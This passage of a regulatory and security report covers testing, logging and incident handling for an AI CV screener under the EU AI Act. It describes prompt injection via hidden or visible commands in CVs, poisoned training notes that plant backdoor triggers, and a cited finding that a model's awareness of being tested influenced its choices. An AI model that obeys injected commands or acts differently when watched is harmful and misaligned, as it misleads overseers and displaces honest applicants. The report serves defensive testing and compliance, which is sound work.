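A real model can give a different kind of false reassurance if it recognises that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an analysis of Anthropic's published results, reports that 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 showed signs that awareness of being tested had influenced one of the model's choices. Those audits covered general behaviour rather than prompt injection, and Anthropic gave little indication of how the awareness changed the results. Still, the screener's provider can easily reduce this risk by making its test CVs look real, with realistic names instead of "Test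 Candidate 17" and varied layouts instead of one repeated 300 times.

### Testing for poison without knowing the trigger

Because the tester does not know a backdoor's trigger, ordinary tests measure something different from what the company needs to know.

Suppose the company scores 3,000 ordinary CVs with known ratings and finds nothing odd. That supports the claim that fewer than 0.1% of ordinary CVs set off a backdoor. The model could still have a backdoor, because the attacker decides which CVs contain the trigger, and it may work every time on those.

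If the trigger is an obscure training course that appears in one CV in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 26% chance of including it. The company would need about 30,000 CVs for a 95% chance, and it would still have to notice that one score was too high. A trigger string that the attacker invented will not appear in ordinary CVs, however many the company tests.

The company can get better evidence by poisoning a copy of its training notes. It adds 50 notes that link a chosen phrase to top ratings and checks whether its searches find them. It then trains a test version of the model on the copy to see whether 50 notes are enough to create the backdoor and, if so, whether its scans of the finished model detect it. This is a sensible way to test the resistance to poisoning that the draft standard lists.

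If the checks find 20 out of 20 planted backdoors, the company can say with 95% confidence that the checks would find at least 86% of similar backdoors. Real attackers may use triggers that the testers never thought of, and the result may not hold for those. The testers should therefore vary the triggers as widely as they can, including a writing style, an ordinary detail such as a university, and a combination of two common phrases. Someone who didn't write the searches should choose the triggers.

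The company also has to test the version it will sell, after the last round of training, because clean fine-tuning can activate a hidden backdoor. This happened in experiments by Hu and colleagues.

### A test plan for the CV screener

The pass marks should start from the number of people who may be harmed. Suppose the company decides that, for every 20,000 CVs, at most two honest applicants may lose an interview to manipulation. If about 200 CVs a year are manipulated, at most 1% of those may succeed. This limit is only an illustration, and others could reasonably choose a stricter one.

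The same percentage can mean very different numbers of people. About 1,000 of the 20,000 applicants reach the shortlist. If the defences wrongly dropped 1% of them, ten honest applicants would lose an interview, five times as many as the limit for manipulation allows. To keep each harm to two people a year, the company has to limit wrongful drops to 0.2%.

| Test | Attacker | Size | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
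| Hidden skills, qualifications and commands | Knows how the software extracts text; one try | 3,000 files with many ways of hiding text | No hidden text reaches the model |
| Visible commands, static | Does not know the defences; one try | 473 different wordings | At most one undeserved place on the shortlist |
| Visible commands, adaptive | Knows the prompt and defences; 100 tries | 60 pairs of a weak CV and a job | At most three pairs broken |
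| Commands aimed at tools or other people's data | Knows the tools; 100 tries | 30 scenarios | None succeeds |
| Strong, honest CVs | None | 1,500, including unusual layouts and career breaks | None drops off the shortlist |
| Poisoned training notes | Knows the data checks; adds 50 notes | 20 different triggers | The checks find all 20 |
| Scoring guides | Has an editor's password | Every way of changing a guide | No change takes effect without a second person's approval |

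The first row is strict because ordinary code should keep hidden text away from the model, and the company can check this automatically without relying on a score from the model. A pass is evidence that the rate is below 0.1%, if the files are varied enough. The second row allows one successful attack in 473 so that a good product doesn't fail through bad luck.

The adaptive test has the most lenient mark. Three broken pairs out of 60 would still be compatible with a true rate of about 12% of pairs. A mark of zero would be better for applicants, but probably few current models would reach it, given Google DeepMind's results with harmless-looking goals. A company that set a mark of zero might also be tempted to choose a weaker attacker. Because applicants share texts that work, the lenient mark is defensible only if the company also copies each successful text into 473 other weak CVs and fixes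 the weakness before release when the text works in more than one of them.

Testing alone is not enough for the fourth row. If no attack succeeds in thirty scenarios, the company can conclude only that attacks succeed in fewer than about 10% of scenarios, and that limit is far too high for leaked personal data. The company should also inspect the code to confirm that the model reading the CVs has no tools and no access to other applicants' files, because inspection can show that a command cannot reach the data, while a limited number of attempts cannot.

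The plan takes at most about 13,000 scorings, fewer than the screener performs for one employer in a year. Because passing seven separate tests does not show that the parts are safe together, the company should add a red-team exercise that combines attacks. For example, one tester with a recruiter's account could type commands into the screener while another submits manipulated CVs.

The static tests should run automatically after every change to the model, prompts, extraction software or scoring guides. ResumeShield includes such a check, which blocks a release if the defence no longer reduces attack success by at least 95%. A minimum reduction is a poor pass mark on its own, though. If 60% of attacks succeed against an undefended screener, a 95% reduction still lets 3% succeed, three times the company's limit.

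A new language model or tool warrants running the full test plan. Even if nothing changes, it would be reasonable to repeat the adaptive tests every six months with the newest attacking model.

### Who should set the pass marks?

At present, the provider sets the pass mark. This has practical advantages, because the provider knows what its product does and can raise the mark as soon as a new attack appears. But the provider also profits from a pass, and it can make the test easier without changing the mark by allowing the attacker fewer tries or using an older attacking model.

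A standard could take some of these choices away from the provider. In their draft's scope statement, CEN and CENELEC promise "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. If the final text contained figures, an authority could hold every provider to them. But the standards bodies may struggle to agree on any. The JRC observed in 2024 that they often had difficulty agreeing even on which standards the Act needed and what each should cover. Companies that help write a standard also have an interest in limits their products can meet.

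A numerical limit in a standard can also go out of date quickly. It is meaningful only for a particular test, and developers will train their models to pass that test. Talluri notes that new attacks have overturned the rankings of image-recognition models on fixed test suites. A 1% limit based on the attacks of 2027 might mean very little two years later.

Under both arrangements, engineers would largely decide how many honest applicants may lose an interview, although Teichmann regards such limits as partly political and ethical. A public authority could consult applicants and set a limit for recruitment. But it would need separate limits for credit scoring, education and every other use on the Act's list, and it has little experience with any of them.

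The strongest case is for dividing the decision between a technical standard and a public body. The standard can settle, for all products, how to describe an attacker, how many attempts support a claim and how to count duplicates. The public body should set at least a minimum pass mark for each use, because how much harm is acceptable is not a technical question. Providers could then exceed that minimum. The Act does not require this division, and a provider that has to test in 2027 cannot wait for it.

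A common way of reporting results would help even before anyone agrees on limits. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic publishes attack success rates for different products, with and without safeguards, while OpenAI's document for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for robustness against attacks OpenAI already knew, where higher is better. An employer choosing between two screeners would have the same difficulty comparing results. It can ask each seller who the test attacker was, how many tries they had, how many different strategies they used, and how many honest applicants the defences turned away.

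## Records, monitoring and incidents after release

A seller can reliably tell an employer how it tested its screener only if it kept records. The AI Act requires such records for high-risk systems. It also requires the seller to monitor the screener after release, because an attack unknown during testing can spread among applicants a year later.

### When each duty starts

| Duty | Applies to the screener from |
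|---|---|
| Reporting breaches of personal data (GDPR) | Already applies |
| Reporting exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents (Cyber Resilience Act), if the screener is a product under that Act | 11 September 2026 |
| Technical file, logs and instructions for use (AI Act, Articles 11 to 13) | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring and log-keeping by the employer (Article 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring by the provider and reports of serious incidents (Articles 72 and 73) | In practice, 2 December 2027 |

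Older guides give a different date for the last row. BABL AI's *EU Commission Seeks Feedback on Draft Guidance for AI Incident Reporting*, for example, gives August 2026. In the Omnibus, the European Union postponed only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in another chapter, so formally they have applied since 2 August 2026. But they apply only to providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk are in the postponed part. On the most natural reading, the two articles have nothing to apply to until December 2027.

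### The technical file

Article 11 requires the software company to complete a technical file before the screener goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents. The most relevant to attacks are:

- the pre-trained models and other outside components the company used, and how it changed them;
- where the training data came from and how the company selected and cleaned it;
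- the cybersecurity measures;
- test methods, metrics and results, with dated and signed reports;
- the risk management system, and later changes to the product;
- the plan for monitoring after release.

The company must also list the harmonised standards it applied or describe in detail what it did instead. No harmonised cybersecurity standard exists yet, so it has to write the description. It can do this by extending its threat table to show, for each threat, the measure, the test, the result and the reason for accepting the remaining risk.

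The company has to keep the file for ten years after the screener goes on the market. Small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to produce. The form reduces the paperwork but not the security that the screener needs.

### A checklist made with a bank

Punzi and colleagues turned Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into a checklist with 94 items and 488 guiding questions. University researchers developed it with a bank's AI developers and compliance staff, for a recruitment system that uses another company's language model. On Article 15, they ask among other things:

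- whether the provider has a procedure for "white-fonting attacks", which hide white text on a white page;
- how it checks pre-trained components, and how it authenticates and logs updates to them;
- whether it reassesses the risks after an update or retraining;
- whether it collects logs and data securely after an incident such as poisoning, so that someone can analyse them later.

A company could easily overlook the last point, because engineers rushing to repair a fault may overwrite the evidence of its cause.

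The checklist works well for finding omissions but cannot show whether a defence is strong enough, because providers choose and justify their own pass marks. The bank's system used the language model without further training, so the questions on data deal mainly with test data. A company that fine-tunes a model on recruiters' notes needs to add questions about who wrote the notes. Punzi and colleagues have not yet evaluated the checklist with users in real projects, and no job applicants took part in writing it.

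### What to log

Article 12 requires the screener to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider and the employer. For each CV, the screener should record at least:

- a hash of the original file and a reference to where the employer keeps it;
- the method that extracted the text, any errors, and the exact text the model received;
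- the versions of the model, prompt, software and scoring guide;
- the score, the rank and any change the recruiter made.

For cases of hidden text, the most important log entry is the text the model received, and a company that logs only scores will not have it. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the log should also include the version identifier returned with each answer. Punzi and colleagues ask whether a provider can reconstruct an external model's contribution to a result from such records.

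Both the provider and the employer must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That may be too short for a backdoor, which can go unnoticed for years. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft standard on logging, would require them to keep logs longer where harm is irreversible, until somebody can identify the harm and its cause. A missed job is often hard to put right, so this rule could well apply to the screener. But publication is not due until 30 May 2027, and the draft is not a harmonised standard.

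However, the logs contain personal data, which data protection law forbids the company to keep longer than necessary. A reasonable compromise is to delete the full text some months after the employer fills the job, and keep scores, hashes and version numbers longer. The company should also protect the logs from tampering and treat the text in them as untrusted. If it uses a language model to summarise the logs, a command hidden in a CV could affect that model too.

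### What to tell employers

Under Article 13, the instructions for use must state the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the company tested and that employers can expect. They must also describe known circumstances that could lower it and explain how to collect and read the logs.

To help an employer, a company has to report specific test results rather than a general claim such as "the system resists prompt injection." It could report, for example, that no hidden text reached the model in 3,000 PDF files, that visible commands got 2 of 60 weak CVs onto the shortlist when the attacker had 100 tries, and that it did not test scanned CVs. An employer that receives many scans would then know to check them by hand.

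Companies can reasonably worry that disclosing the wording of successful attacks would help attackers, and they can keep that wording to themselves or show it only to an authority. They have much less reason to worry about disclosing success rates and untested file types. Applicants can discover by experiment that attacks in scanned documents work, but an employer can't address the gap without knowing about it.

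### Monitoring by the provider and the employer

Article 72 requires the software company to collect and analyse data on the screener's performance for as long as the product is in use, following a written plan. The Commission originally had to prescribe a template for the plan, but under the Omnibus it will publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. The duties for the screener begin three months after that date, so the company should draft its plan before the guidance is due.

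The plan needs numbers that trigger action. An employer with 20,000 CVs a year receives about 385 a week, and at the usual rate of 1%, about four of them contain hidden text. If applicants acted independently, ten or more such CVs would arrive in one week only about once in three years. An alarm set at ten a week would therefore rarely go off by chance. If it did go off, applicants would probably have started to copy a trick from one another.

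That alarm counts attempted attacks. To find successful ones, the company can compare the text the model received with the visible page, look for identical passages in top-scoring CVs, and rescore its reference CVs every day. It should also log any check that fails to run. Under CEN's draft, an expected change that does not happen counts as an event.

Employers see things the software company cannot, such as an interviewee who has none of the skills listed in the CV. Article 26 requires them to monitor the screener and pass on relevant information. A button marked "CV does not match the candidate" would probably prompt more reports than a paragraph in the manual. The company can see a pattern across customers even when each employer has only one or two odd cases.

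### What the supplier does not have to disclose

The software company needs information about the language model for its technical file, and the supplier has much of it. Punzi and colleagues compare two lists in the Act, Annexes XI and XII. Annex XII covers what the supplier must give companies that build on its model, mostly a high-level description of the model, its development and the origin of its data. Annex XI adds a detailed account of the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, but the supplier must give that only to the AI Office and national authorities.

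The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice largely follows the same division, and suppliers can withhold trade secrets. Punzi and colleagues conclude that a provider may therefore lack the evidence to show that its system complies. An authority investigating the screener could learn more about the model than the company that sells the screener, because the authority can ask the AI Office to enforce access.

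The written agreement required by Article 25(4) is the main way to narrow this gap.

| What the software company lacks | Term to ask for | What it still will not know |
|---|---|---|
| How well this version resists injection | Test results for each version, with the attacker's knowledge, number of tries and safeguards | How the model behaves when it scores CVs |
| Details of training and data checks | A summary for the risk assessment, and a promise to give authorities the rest directly | Anything the supplier keeps as a trade secret |
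| Warning of changes | A fixed version, six months' notice before it is withdrawn, and early access to its replacement | Faults the supplier introduces by accident |
| News of poisoning or a break-in | Notice within 24 hours of discovery | Poisoning that the supplier has not found |
| Evidence after an incident | A version identifier with every answer, and preservation of logs on request | Events the supplier never logged |

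The company should also get written permission to attack the model in tests and a statement of whether the supplier considers it suitable for high-risk uses. If the supplier considers it unsuitable, the company should look for another model.

A small company has little power to negotiate these terms. The AI Office is supposed to recommend voluntary template contract terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues it has not yet published any. They point to two existing sets of clauses, one for public bodies that buy AI and one from the Society for Computers and Law, a British association. If a supplier refuses all the terms, the company can choose a downloadable model, which at least prevents unannounced changes. None of these assurances replaces the company's own checks on the model.

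### When the supplier updates the model

A new version of the language model may resist known attacks better but score CVs differently or obey injected instructions in a wording that the old version ignored. The company must also repeat the fine-tuning on the new version, which can bring back any poison in the notes.

If an update is a substantial modification, the company has to carry out a new conformity assessment. A change that the company planned for in its original assessment does not count as substantial. Punzi and colleagues give a new version of the underlying language model as an example of a change that could be substantial.

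| Change | Tests to run first | Substantial modification? |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier alters the model without changing its name | Reference CVs and static attacks; the full plan if scores shift | Probably not, if results stay within the planned limits |
| New version of the same model | Full test plan, including adaptive attacks, honest CVs, poisoned notes and backdoor scans | Probably not, if the company planned for it and the new version passes; otherwise likely |
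| Model from a different supplier | The same, plus a new supplier agreement and risk assessment | Probably |
| Screener starts to reject applicants without human review | The same, plus tests of the new decision process | Almost certainly |

The company can therefore avoid some new assessments by planning for model changes in its first one. That assessment could provide for replacing the model with a later version from the same supplier, and set out the tests and pass marks that the replacement must meet. It is unclear how broad such a plan can be, because a company cannot foresee the behaviour of a model that does not exist yet, and an authority might reasonably reject a plan that allows any model at all.

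The company carries out a new assessment itself, and most of the work is testing it should do anyway, which limits the added burden. If the legal position is doubtful, repeating the assessment is cheaper than defending a decision not to.

### When an attack is a serious incident

Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents to the national authority. An incident is serious if the AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. For a screener, only a breach of fundamental-rights rules is likely. Such a breach can still be a serious incident when a recruiter makes the final decision, because the definition includes indirect causes.

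The Act sets no minimum size for a breach of fundamental rights. Standard Intelligence's *Serious Incident Reporting*, a compliance guide, describes a high threshold of significant interference on a large scale, for example a recruitment system that discriminates by ethnicity or gender against many applicants. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes an early warning system that should help authorities spot harmful patterns. These two ideas conflict somewhat. A high threshold spares authorities many trivial reports, but they will not hear about a trick that denies a few applicants an interview at each of a hundred employers.

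Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but the guidance was still a draft in May. On the current texts, these cases would probably come out as follows:

| Event | Serious incident under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| A few applicants gain interviews through hidden lists of skills | Probably not |
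| A backdoor rejects graduates of a university that mainly serves one ethnic minority | Yes, if it affects many applicants |
| A hidden command makes the screener send out other applicants' data | Possibly, depending on how many people it affects |
| An injection filter wrongly rejects many applicants whose first language is not the employer's | Yes, although nobody attacked the system |

The provider must report an incident as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is two days for a widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several EU countries. A discriminatory backdoor in a product sold across Europe could qualify. These periods can also start when the employer becomes aware of the incident, so the instructions should tell employers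 to report suspicions within a day. The Omnibus left these limits unchanged.

If a model supplier sells its own screener, it reports incidents to the AI Office instead. Banks already report major technology incidents under financial law. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, they must file an additional report under the AI Act only if the incident involves fundamental rights. For a screener, however, that is nearly always the relevant ground for reporting.

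An incident below the threshold may still require a report. Under Article 20, a provider whose system presents a risk to fundamental rights must investigate and inform the authority immediately. CEN uses the general product-safety definition of risk, under which a product presents a risk if the danger exceeds what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose.

### When the Cyber Resilience Act also applies

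If recruiters install the screener as a program, the Cyber Resilience Act probably applies as well. Its manufacturer must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products already on the market. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, an official page on these duties, gives three deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware;
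- a full notification within 72 hours;
- a final report within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for a severe incident.

A single online report normally reaches both the national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

A vulnerability is actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Hidden text in a job application does not meet that test if the software removes it, but arguably does if it gets through because of a fault and raises the applicant's score. A lawyer could still dispute whether a job applicant is a "malicious actor". A leak of applicants' data would be a severe incident, and the employer would also have to notify the data protection authority, normally within 72 hours. The company needs to settle these questions before an incident because the first deadline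 is one day.

### One incident from first signal to closure

Suppose that in spring 2028 the software company has 40 customers, which together have received 400,000 CVs in six months. One customer advertises a job that attracts 500 applicants, 25 of whom will get interviews. Normally about 5% of applicants score above 85. This time 41 do, and 16 of their CVs contain almost the same list of skills.

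| Day | What the company does | Record that makes it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investigates an alarm about high scores and finds the shared list | Scores and the text the model received |
| 1 | Opens the files and sees that the list is invisible on the page | Original CVs |
| 2 | Finds that page recognition timed out on very long files, and that the software then used the text stored in the file | Extraction method and errors for each CV |
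| 2 | Saves a copy of the running system, then switches off this fallback and asks employers to pause affected shortlists | Software versions and settings; list of jobs |
| 3–5 | Finds every CV that went through the fallback and rescores those with hidden text | Extraction logs from all customers |
| 6 | Sends each employer corrected rankings | Earlier scores and ranks |
| 10 | Releases a tested repair | Test files and earlier results |

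The company makes the copy first because on day 2 it does not yet know how serious the incident is. If it is serious, Article 73 forbids changes that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until the provider has informed the authorities.

About 2,000 CVs went through the fallback, and 90 of them (4.5%) contained hidden text. The usual rate is 1%, but an online guide had advised applicants to add dozens of blank pages. The company rescores the 90 CVs using only their visible text. It does not need to rescore the others, because the screener scores each CV separately. Of the 34 manipulated CVs that had reached a shortlist, 22 drop off, so 22 other applicants had lost a place.

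This is about 1.1 displaced applicants per 20,000 CVs, below the limit of two in the company's test plan. But nine of the 22 had applied for the same job, at an employer that received only 10,000 CVs in those six months. For that employer the rate is 18 per 20,000, so the company cannot use the average to argue that the screener performed acceptably.

Fourteen of the 22 displaced applicants applied for jobs that are still open, and recruiters can consider them now. The other eight applied for jobs that have been filled, and the employer has already deleted contact details for three of them. The AI Act does not expressly require anyone to notify the displaced applicants, but employers should, since these applicants have no other way to find out and may want to apply again. Employers should also ask the 90 applicants for an explanation before treating them as dishonest.

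**Reports.** The company finds no sign that the displaced applicants belong disproportionately to a protected group, though 22 people are too few to be sure. It concludes that this is probably not a serious incident and records its reasons, but still informs the national authority because Article 20 may require it. If the screener is an installed program, the company also sends an early warning under the Cyber Resilience Act by day 3, because it confirmed on day 2 that applicants were exploiting a fault.

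The fixed version sends the CV to a recruiter when page recognition fails, instead of using the stored text. The company tests it on 3,000 new long files with hidden text. None of the hidden text reaches the model, which suggests that the failure rate is below 0.1%. The company also checks that honest applicants with long academic CVs are still considered. The original assessment provided for repairs to text extraction, so the change is probably not a substantial modification.

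The company also removes recruiters' notes on the 90 applicants from the next training set, using the record numbers that link notes to CVs. It closes the incident after four weekly checks find no hidden text in the model's input. It then notices in the old logs that page recognition had been failing more often for three weeks before the first alarm, and it adds that failure rate to the monitoring plan.
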